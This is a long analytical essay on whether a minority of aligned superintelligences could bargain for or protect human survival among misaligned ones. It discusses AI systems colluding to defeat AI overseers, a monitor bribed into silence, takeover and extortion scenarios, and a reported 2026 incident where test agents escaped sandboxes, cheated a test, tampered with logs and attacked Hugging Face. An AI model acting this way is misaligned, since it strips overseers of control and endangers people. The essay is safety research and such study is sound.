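An aligned minority has the most influence when another system is close to winning. Suppose that a misaligned leader holds 30% of the power and seven other systems hold 10% each. Any four of the seven can outweigh the leader, so if one of the seven is aligned, the others don't need its help. But if the leader holds 45%, an aligned system holds 10% and the remaining misaligned systems hold 45% between them, those remaining systems can only match the leader unless the aligned system joins them.

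None of this protects people directly. A balance of power preserves the independence of those strong enough to take part in it, sometimes at the expense of everyone else. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided all of Poland among themselves, partly so that none would gain more than the others. As Carlsmith warns, many misaligned systems can shut people out of power while still competing with one another. Two evenly matched alliances could also fight the long, indecisive war in which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein fear humanity would be a civilian casualty.

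If the systems made peace, people could also lose the benefit of the systems' rivalry. Thompson expects misaligned superintelligences to restrain themselves if people can flee from one to another, but that incentive would disappear if the superintelligences agreed to send all refugees back. Thompson also relies on what economists call an encompassing interest. A ruler who takes a share of everything its subjects produce loses income by ruining them, even without rivals. This incentive could survive an agreement among the superintelligences, but only while people produced something worth taking.

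### The case for a pact that excludes people

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, doubts that the rivalry would help people. In *AGI Ruin*, he imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals living alongside humanity. He thinks the "natural and obvious" equilibrium is for the twenty to cooperate with each other and not with people. They could examine one another's code to work out whether the others would keep their promises, which people could not do reliably.

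In one of Yudkowsky's examples, people try to play two AIs off against each other. The first designs molecular machinery and secretly wants to make staples. The second checks the designs for danger and secretly wants to make paperclips. The designer doesn't know what the checker wants, but it can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets a dangerous design through. If the checker can verify this commitment, it does better by staying silent than by warning people. In another version, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in its design. The checker can see, but people can't, that this superintelligence would divide the universe between the two AIs.

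An AI that wants to make staples and one that wants to make paperclips would have a reason to cooperate, because each would rather have half the universe, or even a one in two chance of all of it, than be switched off by people and get nothing. This holds despite the common objection that whatever part of the universe becomes staples can't become paperclips. Only goals that were exact opposites, such as making as many paperclips as possible and making as few as possible, would leave no room for a deal. Developers might try to create such pairs, but that would take far more control over an AI's goals than they have now.

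A second objection is that the partners would turn on each other as soon as one became strong enough. They may well do so, but that would hardly help people if the alliance had already removed them. A third is that even a superintelligence may find it very difficult to inspect code. The goals of a neural network are not written in its code, and a system could sign an agreement while keeping a hidden copy of itself that did not intend to honour it. This is the strongest of the three objections, because the pact depends on each party being able to trust the others.

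Ruthenis describes two arguments that misaligned superintelligences could unite. According to one, good reasoners become more alike as they improve, so each superintelligence could predict the others by examining its own reasoning, and they could conspire without exchanging a message. Ruthenis finds such arguments plausible but thinks misaligned superintelligences could also unite by more ordinary means.

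A standard prisoner's dilemma illustrates how alike misaligned AIs would have to be to cooperate. Suppose two AIs under human supervision can each join a plot or report it. If both join, each gets a payoff of 3; if both report, each gets 1; and if only one reports, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each AI does better by reporting, whatever the other does. But if each assigns probability *m* to the other making the same choice as itself, the expected payoff is 3*m* for joining and 5 − 4*m* for reporting, so joining is better once *m* exceeds about 71%. An aligned system that reasoned equally well would still report the plot because its goals are different.

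The other argument is that superintelligences could jointly build a successor whose goals were a weighted sum of their own, then hand it all their resources. People couldn't join because they don't know how to specify their own values or check that the successor had them.

Ruthenis's own argument is that superintelligences would communicate with each other better than with people, who would be in the position of a tribe trying to play two colonial powers off against each other. The two powers hate each other more than they dislike the tribe, but they meet far more often and understand each other far better. Each soon learns what the tribe is offering the other and can make the other a better offer, so they end up dividing the territory between them.

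Readers objected that colonial powers fought each other constantly, and that the choice of ally mattered to the people they colonised. One suggested that this partly explained why the Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot, but didn't claim that colonised peoples generally ended up better off. History partly supports both sides. European powers fought over North America for much of the eighteenth century but later divided most of Africa without a major war among themselves, and the inhabitants had little protection in either case.

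Yudkowsky and Ruthenis are both writing about superintelligences that don't care about people. An aligned superintelligence could inspect code, make commitments and negotiate as quickly as any other. If two of Yudkowsky's twenty were aligned, they could make human survival a condition of joining the pact. The two arguments therefore count heavily against humanity joining a coalition on its own, but much less against an aligned minority joining on its behalf. However, the other eighteen may not need the aligned two, and could exclude them along with the people they want to protect.

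### Can people design collusion away?

Collusion is harder when it requires many different systems, when a single informer can ruin the plot, and when the systems can exchange little information. If a plot needed twenty systems to stay silent, and each had an independent 95% chance of doing so, a plotter would have only a 38% chance of the other nineteen all staying silent.

One of Ruthenis's readers pointed out that software services often work under such conditions already, answering a short request and then discarding it. An AI used in this way might review a hospital patient's treatment and, milliseconds later, check whether a building was stable, without knowing who had asked or whether anyone was watching. It would therefore have little opportunity to plan a conspiracy.

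These measures suit AI systems that people still control. Superintelligences free to pursue their own goals could talk to each other without limit and deal with each other repeatedly, and they wouldn't need unanimity to overpower people. Good design could delay or prevent that situation, but could do little to lower the threshold afterwards.

John Wentworth's objection in *Godzilla Strategies* would apply even if the systems never colluded. People would use one AI to oversee another because they couldn't spot the problems themselves, so nobody would notice if the overseer failed. Several readers replied that engineers routinely build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Hadoop, which stores large amounts of data, keeps three copies of everything. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of being lost, the chance of losing all three would be one in a million.

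Wentworth answered that data storage rests on a well-tested mathematical theory, and that alignment has no comparable theory. It is also doubtful that the failures would be independent, because misaligned superintelligences, unlike disks, could choose when to fail and behave well until they were all ready to stop.

Another reader of *Godzilla Strategies* questioned the image of adding a second monster, since the alternative to dividing power between two different AIs is a single AI with twice the resources. This is the right comparison for the critical-mass argument. Wentworth gives good reasons not to rely on AI rivalry, but relying on a single superintelligence with a 10% chance of being aligned is hardly safer. Wentworth allows that AI rivalry probably wouldn't ruin a plan that had already solved the hard parts of alignment, for instance through a detailed understanding of how the systems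 work internally, but thinks it would add little and might well make the plan worse. That understanding would do more for an aligned minority, because it would help aligned systems recognise each other.

### Simple goals and complicated ones

Aligned systems might form a coalition and still fall behind. A superintelligence that builds a more capable successor has its own alignment problem, because the successor may not share its goals. If its goal is simple and explicit, such as making paperclips, it can write that goal into the successor and check that the successor has it. Human values are complicated, and a system that learned them from examples might not be able to state them precisely. It would then have to improve slowly or risk creating something that no longer cared about people.

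The aligned side would therefore have a particular interest in agreements that limited self-improvement and stopped anyone from building dangerous new systems. Systems with simple goals would have less reason to sign. Such limits would make the signatories somewhat less capable, but systems that accepted limits for the common good might find it easier to trust each other.

But misaligned goals could also be complicated. Developers currently train AI systems instead of writing their goals by hand, and a failed attempt at alignment could easily produce values as complicated as human ones. Systems with such values would have the same reason as aligned systems to fear their successors. The main division might then be between systems with simple goals and systems with complicated ones, and an aligned minority could find many allies among the misaligned. These allies would agree only on slowing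 down AI development, so the aligned systems would still have to persuade them to spare people.

### Coordination among current AI agents

In July 2026, several AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems (2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

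According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, about 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox meant to isolate it, used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on a test. Within four hours they had found a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it, and also tried to tamper with the logs. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of this effort.

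The incident weakens the case for relying on isolation or large numbers to prevent collusion. The agents could leave messages, so they didn't need to inspect each other's code or reason about what a similar mind would do. But they all came from one developer and were trying to cheat on the same test, and one agent's success didn't come at another's expense. The incident is therefore better evidence about how a single developer's systems might act together than about whether misaligned superintelligences from different developers would unite. Aligned systems with a common origin might coordinate just as quickly.

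A closer test would use models from different developers with conflicting goals, and let them gain by working together against a person's interests. It would also include a model trying to protect that person, to see whether the others recruited it, deceived it or left it out. That model's own actions would matter too. About 500 of the agents on the message board did not join the attack on Hugging Face, but an aligned minority could not save anyone from an attack on humanity just by staying out of it.

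## Could an aligned minority bargain for human survival?

An aligned side too weak to win a war might still be able to bargain for human survival by offering the other superintelligences more than they could gain by removing humanity. That gain may be small. Suppose, for illustration, that people and everything they need take up 0.1% of all reachable resources. If the misaligned systems care only about resources, removing people would gain them at most 0.1%, so an aligned side with slightly more than that could offer them a larger share in exchange for leaving people alone. In the containment model, an aligned side facing a united and evenly matched opposition needs half of all systems. The threshold for bargaining could be hundreds of times lower.

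The aligned share has to be secure, because a system that could seize all of it would have no reason to accept a part. How much the aligned side must offer also depends on who would gain from removing humanity. If the misaligned systems would divide the gain among themselves, a total offer of 0.1% is enough. But if any one of ninety misaligned systems could remove humanity alone and keep the whole gain, the aligned side might have to offer 0.1% to each, or 9% in total, unless it could offer some of them a share in return for protecting people from the rest.

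### How cheap would it be to spare the Earth?

In *The Sun is big*, Yudkowsky (2024) argues against the claim that superintelligences would leave people alone because the solar system is large. A superintelligence might surround the Sun with solar collectors, a structure known as a Dyson shell. Leaving a gap so that sunlight still reached the Earth would reduce its energy by about 4.5 ten-billionths. Yudkowsky expects it to refuse anyway. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it.

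Some readers objected to the comparison because Arnault has given large sums to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another reader pointed out that people would be asking to keep something they already have, not for a gift. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that donors give to causes they care about, and that the essay is about systems that don't care about people at all.

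An aligned minority would want to trade some of its energy for human survival. By Yudkowsky's estimate of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, a system with a billionth of the Sun's output could offer that amount twice over. Keeping people alive without the rest of the biosphere would take even less energy. Yudkowsky notes that a human body uses about 100 watts, so everyone together uses 800 gigawatts, roughly a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

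But an AI that spared humanity would give up more than sunlight. Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that an indifferent AI would use the biosphere as fuel. By his rough recollection, burning a square metre of it releases ten times the energy that the same area receives from a day's sunlight. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, Yudkowsky says that consuming the energy on the Earth's surface would let an AI start colonising the universe slightly earlier. A slight delay may hardly matter to an AI with no rivals, but it could matter a great deal in a race. Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, lists a case in which several AIs compete in a massive industrial expansion, cannot coordinate, and would each lose a substantial fraction of their resources by keeping people alive.

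Sparing humanity would therefore mean giving up the largest share of usable resources at the start, when Earth holds most of them, and a smaller share as the superintelligences spread into space. An aligned side could offer the others a future share of the resources in space in exchange for restraint now, but the others would have to believe that it would still be around to deliver that share.

Human resistance could also change how much an aligned minority would have to offer. Levin, in a forum note that disputes parts of Greenblatt's analysis, thinks people would fight back and expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. Resistance makes people harder to remove, which reduces the offer needed to protect them. But it also gives a misaligned system a reason to remove them besides gaining resources, so an offer that made up only for those resources would be too small.

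The aligned side would need to offer less if the misaligned systems cared slightly about people. According to one of Yudkowsky's readers, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that superintelligences might, and the researcher Carl Shulman largely agrees. If a system would give up 0.04% of all resources to keep people alive and could gain 0.1% by removing them, the aligned side would need to add only 0.06%. Yudkowsky grants that a tiny amount of caring would be enough, but thinks it is as hard to instil as full alignment. He compares it to building a computer that runs Windows 11 only a tiny fraction of the time, which still requires writing all of Windows 11. Other readers added that a system might value a person's life at one dollar when saving it costs far more, or might care about some distorted version of people instead.

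### The range of deals that beat war

A misaligned coalition might prefer to take the aligned side's share by force instead of accepting a deal. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon 1995), which sets out political scientists' standard model of this choice, shows that under very broad conditions, rational states have some settlement that both would prefer to fighting, because they could divide what war would have destroyed.

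Suppose, for illustration, that the aligned side would win a war with probability 0.2, and that each side would lose 0.1 of the total by fighting. War is then worth 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to the aligned side and 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 to its opponents. Both sides prefer any split that gives the aligned side between 0.1 and 0.3, since its opponents then keep more than 0.7. In general, if the aligned side's chance of winning is *w* and each side would lose *k* by fighting, both prefer a deal to war when the aligned side's share is between *w* − *k* and *w* + *k*.

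| Chance that the aligned side wins | Cost of war to each side | Aligned shares that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 10% to 30% |
| 5% | 10% | up to 15% |
| 0% | 1% | up to 1% |
| 0% | 0.01% | up to 0.01% |

In the third row, the aligned side is certain to lose a war, but its opponents would rather leave it with anything up to 1% than fight for it. That is ten times the share needed for human survival in the example at the start of this section. A small aligned share can be safe because it is too small to be worth a war. In the last row, war uses up so few resources that the aligned side could not keep enough to secure human survival.

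Goldstein declines to apply the model to AIs vastly stronger than people because the costs of conflict shrink as the gap in power grows. People do not bargain with ants before stepping on an anthill. Humanity alone would probably be in the position shown in the last row, but an aligned superintelligence with even modest defences could be in a much better one.

### Why the two sides might fight anyway

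Wars happen even though a range of deals would leave both sides better off than fighting. Fearon finds essentially two explanations consistent with both sides being rational. One is that each side has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. The other is that the parties cannot commit to keeping a deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both apply to conflict between AGIs, so their models leave out bargaining.

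Private information can prevent a deal because the two sides may disagree about who would win. If the aligned side put its chance at 50% and expected to lose the equivalent of 10% of the stakes by fighting, it would reject any share below 40%. If its opponents put that chance at 20% and expected the same loss, they would offer 30% at most. With these losses, no deal is possible once the aligned side's estimate exceeds its opponents' by more than 20 percentage points. Each side also gains by appearing stronger than it is, so neither can take the other's word. They may have no safe way to prove their strength, because revealing how a system's defences work could make them easier to defeat.

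Goldstein argues that estimates of each side's chances would be especially unreliable in a war between AI and humanity. Benchmark scores do not translate into chances of victory, there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from, and AIs and people may analyse the same evidence differently. Superintelligences would probably be better at assessing each other than people are at assessing AI, but they would also have no past wars to learn from. War is also more likely if it would do little damage, since even a small disagreement about the chances of victory then outweighs the two sides' combined losses.

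The commitment problem can cause a war even if both sides agree on each side's chance of winning. Suppose the aligned side accepts 20% today, when its chance of winning is 20%, and a rival's faster growth then reduces that chance to 5%. According to the second row of the table, the rival would now rather fight than leave the aligned side more than 15%. The aligned side can foresee this, so the original offer is worth less to it than a guaranteed 20%.

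Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe this situation as one between a leader and a laggard. The laggard has no reason to make concessions, because the leader would still benefit from attacking afterwards. If capability grows at least linearly with time, the leader's chance of winning stays the same or rises, and anything it extracts from the laggard increases its later incentive to attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allow that a leader with much to gain from trade might keep to an agreement, as might AGIs built to tell the truth and honour bargains. An aligned system might well have that character, but the bargain depends on the leader keeping its promise, and the leader may be misaligned.

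Goldstein adds that sudden jumps in capability are more dangerous than steady growth, because rational parties can sometimes keep adjusting a deal to gradual change. He also points out that some bargains would themselves shift power. For example, if one side wants the right to improve itself, any compromise that allows a little improvement also shifts a little power to that side. As a remedy, he suggests capping the growth of AI capabilities.

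Human survival cannot be divided between the parties to a bargain, but this need not stop an aligned side from trading energy or computing power for it. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are not a separate cause of war and are really commitment problems. The parties could still compensate each other with something else, or draw lots with the same odds as a war and avoid the damage of fighting. The obstacle is that the loser might not accept the result.

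Handing over resources in yearly instalments would reduce the need for trust. If removing people would gain a misaligned system 0.1% of each year's output, the aligned side could give it slightly more than that every year and stop if anyone harmed people. The misaligned system would then gain more by keeping the deal than by breaking it, whatever it had promised. This works only while the aligned side can protect the resources it draws on, which depends on whether its share lasts.

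Reputation might also help. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that a superintelligence could spare humanity, using few resources, to show others that it does not betray those who have cooperated with it. Another replied that superintelligences might regard people as little more than rocks, and so would conclude nothing from how one of them treated people. This reply is weaker if some of the other superintelligences are aligned, because they would notice and might refuse to trade with a system that had harmed people.

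### Trade between systems that want different things

A deal is easier when the parties do not want the same resources. In Forethought's model of moral diversity, a rare actor can get a great deal this way without any power over the others. The model concerns human powerholders after an intelligence explosion, not AI systems, and it credits the basic idea to the philosopher Will MacAskill. It imagines an auction of the resources of space. The easygoers bid up prices in the Milky Way and nearby galaxies, where they want to live. Distant galaxies stay cheap, and the bodhisattvas, who want to fill them with flourishing beings, split them with the rivals. If each has the same budget, the bodhisattvas' part is

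*B* / (*R* + *B*),

where *B* is the number of bodhisattvas and *R* the number of rivals. The easygoers do not appear in the formula, however many there are.

If one powerholder in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, the bodhisattvas can expect about 9% of the distant resources with 1,000 powerholders, 43% with 10,000, and almost exactly half with 100,000. So a group with a ten-thousandth of the votes could end up with half of those resources. The percentages for each number of powerholders follow from the model but are not in the piece. Forethought is very unsure how common bodhisattvas are. It multiplies rough guesses for strong moral commitment, sound reflection and the right starting intuitions, and gets a range from one in four to one in a million.

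The advantage largely disappears if more than about 10% of powerholders are rivals. If one powerholder in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in ten is a rival, the bodhisattvas get about 0.1%. That would be a poor result by Forethought's standard, but it could be more than enough for humanity to survive.

Applying the model to superintelligences raises three difficulties. An auction requires the strong to respect the property of the weak, which is in doubt here. In the model, the cheap galaxies are distant, but people live in the Milky Way, where bidding is fiercest. And easygoers may be rarer among AIs than among people. Yudkowsky argues that companies train AI to solve hard problems, which rewards persistence, and that even a lazy AI might build an energetic successor to serve it. As an example of persistence, he cites a 2024 test of OpenAI's o1 in which the computer it was supposed to break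 into had failed to start. It found another way into the surrounding system, started a new copy of the target and had it print the answer.

Ambitious systems might still trade. One that only wanted as much matter and energy as possible would have no attachment to Earth, and should give it up for slightly more matter elsewhere. Forethought is less optimistic about the gains from trade among such actors in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, because parties that all want more of the same resources can make fewer mutually beneficial trades.

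Forethought's piece on moral diversity also describes a deal that would not need an aligned minority. Suppose each of *N* actors values spending on some shared good at a fraction *m* of what it values spending on its own goals. None would fund the good alone, but if all of them agree to contribute one unit, each gets back *mN*, so everyone benefits if *N* is greater than 1/*m*. For example, if two thousand misaligned superintelligences each cared about people a thousandth as much as about their own projects, they could jointly fund human survival and each get back two units for every unit contributed. The slight caring that Christiano describes might therefore be enough in a large population, even if it would not move any single system to act. The agreement would have to be binding, since each system would prefer to let the others contribute.

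### Would misaligned systems spare people for their output?

Thompson asks what humanity could obtain if no aligned system bargained on its behalf. In the model, a superintelligence gives no weight to human welfare and wants to make paperclips. To make them it needs zinc that people own, which it can buy or steal. Thompson then removes people's protections from the model one at a time.

In the first version, a government can punish theft. The superintelligence trades if the penalty makes theft the worse choice and the government would impose it. The government would do so only if punishing harms people less than the theft does. This protection disappears once the superintelligence is too strong for any government. An aligned superintelligence could take the government's place, but only if punishing is likewise less bad for it than allowing the harm.

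In the second version there are several equally strong superintelligences, each dominant in its own area. People can respond to theft by moving some of their production to a rival's area for good. The local system can take everything now, for a payoff *S*, and get only a small amount *s* in every later period. Or it can "skim", taking a moderate amount *T* each time and leaving people enough to make them stay. It skims if

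*δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*),

where *δ* is the value it places on a payoff in the next period relative to the same payoff now. If stealing gains 10, skimming gains 4 and the system gets 1 per period after people have left, it will skim if *δ* is at least two thirds. If people could take little with them, so that it still got 3.5 after they left, *δ* would have to be at least 0.92. (The numbers are illustrations.)

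In the third version, people cannot leave, but the same formula applies because people who have lost everything produce less afterwards. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. Designing AIs to care only about the short term could therefore be dangerous, because short-sighted systems take everything in Thompson's model. Some researchers favour such designs because they could make AIs less inclined to seek power.

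In the last version, the superintelligence has only one chance to take anything. People produce just enough to live on, which leaves little worth stealing, and offer to make more if it pays in advance. It pays if it is patient enough and otherwise ignores them. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot impose sanctions, they cannot leave, and the superintelligence is short-sighted.

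None of the versions lets the superintelligence remove people and mine the zinc with its own machines. If the machines would yield 5 per period, it would prefer them to skimming 4 from people. A more patient superintelligence would have a stronger reason to remove people, because the extra zinc over a long future would outweigh any one-off loss from removing them. Thompson responds in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage. Even if a superintelligence could mine zinc better than people, its computing power might be more valuable elsewhere, in which case it would gain by leaving the mining to them.

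Yudkowsky disputes this argument in *The Sun is big*. He gives a standard example in which one country makes both hot dogs and buns faster than another, yet trade saves the faster country one hour of labour out of 26 and the slower country five out of 50. But the arithmetic assumes that both workforces continue to exist. It doesn't show that people produce more with their land and sunlight than a superintelligence could with the same resources. Horses still had a comparative advantage in something after cars arrived, but owners sent many of them to slaughter because their work no longer paid for their hay. This is a serious objection to the versions of the model in which people are trapped.

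The version with rivals is more promising for an aligned minority. Thompson mentions greater benevolence as one reason a rival might take less, and an aligned system would be such a rival. It could offer people refuge even if their work were worthless, since a misaligned neighbour would lose nothing by letting them go and would gain the land they left. The aligned system would need enough territory for everyone it took in, a way to move them, and defences strong enough to deter attack.

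### Paying a price without paying a ransom

A system that cares about people will give up resources to protect them, and others can exploit this. To bargain for human survival, the aligned side needs to offer only the least that a misaligned system would accept for leaving people alone. An extortionist would instead demand the most that the aligned side would give up, which might be nearly everything it had. An aligned side with 5% of all resources could easily give up 0.1% to meet the minimum and still lose most of the 5% to threats.

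Forethought considers threats a general danger in futures that depend on trade. A group could modify itself or make binding commitments so that it would produce things others regard as bad unless they handed over resources. If enough threats were carried out, the future could be "worse than nothing". Forethought also thinks threats might be quite hard to prevent.

The obvious defence against extortion is to refuse to give in, but this deters threats only if opponents are nearly certain that the refusal is real. Suppose an extortionist demands 4% of all resources and would lose 0.1% by carrying out its threat. The threat is worth making if the chance that the aligned side will give in is above about 2.4%. A commitment to refuse might also come too late. If the extortionist had already committed to carrying out its threat and the aligned side had committed to not giving in, the threat would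 be carried out even though neither gained from it.

Refusing every demand would also rule out fair trades for human survival. Whether a demand is a fair trade or extortion depends on what the other system would do if nobody cared about people. A system that would clear farmland to build solar panels gives something up by leaving the land alone, and compensating it for that loss does not reward a threat. A system that has no use for the farmland, and would destroy it only because someone might offer it something to stop, is extorting. An aligned side could therefore commit to compensating real losses and nothing more. It would have to estimate those losses itself, because every misaligned system would have a reason to exaggerate its interest in farmland.

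Retaliation is difficult too, because the two sides are not alike. Goldstein observes that limits on war usually depend on symmetry, as when each side spares the other's cities to protect its own. AIs may have no civilians or cities, leaving people nothing comparable to hold hostage. He mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal to publish "price lists" for acts of war, and suggests matching each human city to a computing cluster. An aligned superintelligence could carry out such a policy better than people could, provided its opponents had clusters it could reach.

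Another idea from research on conflict between AI systems is a "surrogate goal". Designers would make an aligned system care as much about some worthless object as it does about people. An extortionist could then get the same concessions by threatening the object, and carrying out the threat would hurt nobody. This works only if the extortionist believes that the system cares about the object, and if the system doesn't become more willing to give in.

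An aligned system could also hide that it cared about people, since nobody can extort a system without knowing what it values. But secrecy would stop it from openly bargaining for human survival and make it harder for other aligned systems to recognize it as aligned.

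## What thresholds have been measured or proved in other populations?

The thresholds in the containment and bargaining models depend on quantities that nobody has measured for superintelligences, such as the collaboration cost and the damage a war would do. Nobody has measured the survival threshold directly either, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so by experiment. The nearest evidence is about smaller questions. Researchers have tested how many stubborn members it takes to change a group's habits, first with people and then with language models. Computer scientists have proved how many faulty members a group can have and still reach agreement.

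### A quarter of the group

Theorists and field researchers had estimated that the minority needed to overturn a social convention was between 10% and 40%. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested these estimates on 194 people recruited online, in ten groups of 20 to 30. Members met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face, and each typed a name for it. Pairs earned money if their names matched and lost some if they didn't. Players saw only their own partners' choices and didn't know how large the group was, but every group soon settled on a single name.

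The researchers then added confederates who always used a new name. Each of the five trials compared a group in which confederates made up less than 25% with another of the same size in which they made up at least 25%. The smaller minorities all failed, and by the end only 6% of the other players, on average, were using the new name. The larger minorities all won over most of the other players. The largest minority to fail was 21% and the smallest to succeed was 25%. In one trial, the group that failed had only one fewer confederate than the group that succeeded.

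Ten groups is a small sample, but the result fits a simple model in which players remember about their last twelve encounters and pick the name that would have done best in them. In a large population, the model's tipping point is 24.3%. Longer memories raise it, though it stays well below half. Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not universal, and later work supports them. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), a 2021 experiment by Andreoni and colleagues showed that measurable features of a population predict its tipping point.

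### The same game with language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, used copies of a language model instead of people. In the tests of committed minorities, the agents chose between two letters, Q and M. They gained 100 points for matching their partner, lost 50 for not matching, and remembered only their last few rounds.

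When the agents started without a convention, each model's population settled on M more often than on Q, although single agents showed no significant preference at first. The populations' preference came from how agents reacted to what they had seen. A Llama 3.1 agent that had failed to match with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time.

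The researchers then gave every agent a memory of complete agreement on one letter and counted how many committed agents it took to switch the population to the other.

| Model | Population | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

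These models are old and each figure comes from at most ten runs, so the spread of the thresholds matters more than the exact percentages. In nearly the same game, the threshold ranges from zero to two thirds. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any committed agents.

The threshold also depends on which two conventions compete. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model of large language-model populations to test every pairing of eight words for emotions. In a DeepSeek population, a committed 3% could replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. Another word was replaced without any committed agents, and no committed group of any size could then restore it. Sometimes a minority too small to impose its word directly could succeed by first moving the population to a third word, but fewer than 10% of the routes through one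 intermediate word needed fewer committed agents in total than the direct change.

Everyone in these experiments could meet everyone else. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated 10,000 agents that could meet only their neighbours in a network, with behaviour copied from four language models. On the network with the most unequal connections, the median threshold was 3% when the committed agents took the best-connected positions, 16% when they took random ones, and 35% when they took the least-connected ones. Thresholds again varied widely. Some conventions collapsed without any opposition, while 27 of the cases tested required at least 95% of the agents to be committed.

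The three medians represent nearly the same share of conversations. Agents in these simulations take part in conversations in proportion to their number of links. The best-connected 2.6% of agents (the unrounded median) hold about 16% of all link ends, as do the least-connected 35% and a random 16%. This calculation is not in the paper and is rough because the medians combine many models and word pairs. It suggests that counting agents is the wrong way to measure the threshold, much as counting systems is in the containment model when a few of them hold most of the power.

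These thresholds don't measure how many aligned systems it would take to keep people alive. Agents in the naming game switch names because they are rewarded for matching and neither name is better, so a committed quarter can win over almost everyone else. A misaligned superintelligence would gain nothing by adopting its neighbour's goals. In the models of containment and bargaining, an aligned minority converts nobody and has to protect people while remaining a minority.

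The comparison is closer if the convention is a rule of conduct, such as helping to punish anyone who attacks people. Misaligned systems might follow such a rule because others did, if breaking it left them worse off. A committed aligned minority could then establish the rule without a majority. But a committed hostile minority could overturn it in the same way, and even if 99 of 100 systems obeyed it, the remaining one might be able to kill everyone alone.

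### Why three generals cannot tolerate one traitor

An aligned minority would also have to agree on what to do, and some of its members might be impostors. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) works out when a group can do this. In the problem, generals camped around an enemy city communicate only by messenger, and some of the generals are traitors. One general, the commander, sends an order to the rest, his lieutenants. A reliable method must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

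With three generals and one traitor, no method can meet both conditions:

1. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. The second lieutenant is a traitor and tells the first that the order was to retreat. The first must attack, because a loyal commander told him to.
2. Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He orders the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat. The second is loyal and truthfully tells the first that his order was to retreat.
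3. The first lieutenant receives the same messages in both cases, so he can't tell them apart. Since he must attack in the first case, he also attacks in the second.
4. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must obey the order that he received directly, so he retreats. Two loyal lieutenants have now done different things.

A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two correct versions out of three. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three versions, so they reach the same decision.

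Tolerating *m* traitors takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals, so fewer than a third can be traitors. Tolerating three traitors, for example, takes ten generals, and nine can tolerate only two. Three generals can't tolerate even one traitor, but if nine could tolerate three, then three could tolerate one by each playing the parts of three of the nine. The same bound applies even if the generals only need to attack within ten minutes of each other.

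If the generals can sign their messages in a way that nobody can forge or alter, the bound disappears, and the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are. The traitorous lieutenant in the first step can no longer invent an order to retreat. In the second step, the lieutenants can expose the traitorous commander by showing each other the contradictory orders he signed. They then both follow a default that everyone agreed on beforehand, such as retreating.

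Without signatures, a guarantee of agreement requires more than two thirds of the group to be loyal. An alliance that admits members by an imperfect test may not meet this requirement. In the earlier example of ten aligned systems among a hundred, half of the members admitted by a test with a 10% error rate were impostors, too many to guarantee agreement. With a 1% error rate, about one member in twelve was an impostor, which is within the bound. Signatures would remove this requirement in both cases, provided no superintelligence could forge them.

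But agreeing on a plan doesn't guarantee that it will succeed. Ten aligned systems with perfect signatures could all attack at the same hour and still lose to ninety misaligned ones. If the generals choose a plan by majority vote, signatures ensure that everyone counts the same ballots, but the ten would still be outvoted. Equal voting may also not hold for software, since a system that could pass off a thousand copies of itself as separate parties would have a thousand votes. The problem also assumes that traitors can only lie, not kill the loyal generals before the vote.

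### Hostile agents in groups of language models

The one-third bound describes what a good method can guarantee, and language models may do much worse without one. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, asked 15 honest agents, all copies of a small Llama model, to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. Hostile agents tried to split them by proposing numbers near both ends of the range. In principle, the 15 should tolerate seven hostile agents. In one set of 30 trials with six, they never agreed. With two, they agreed in 0% to 80% of trials, depending on the settings. Even with none, they agreed in only 60% to 90%. Each percentage comes from just ten trials.

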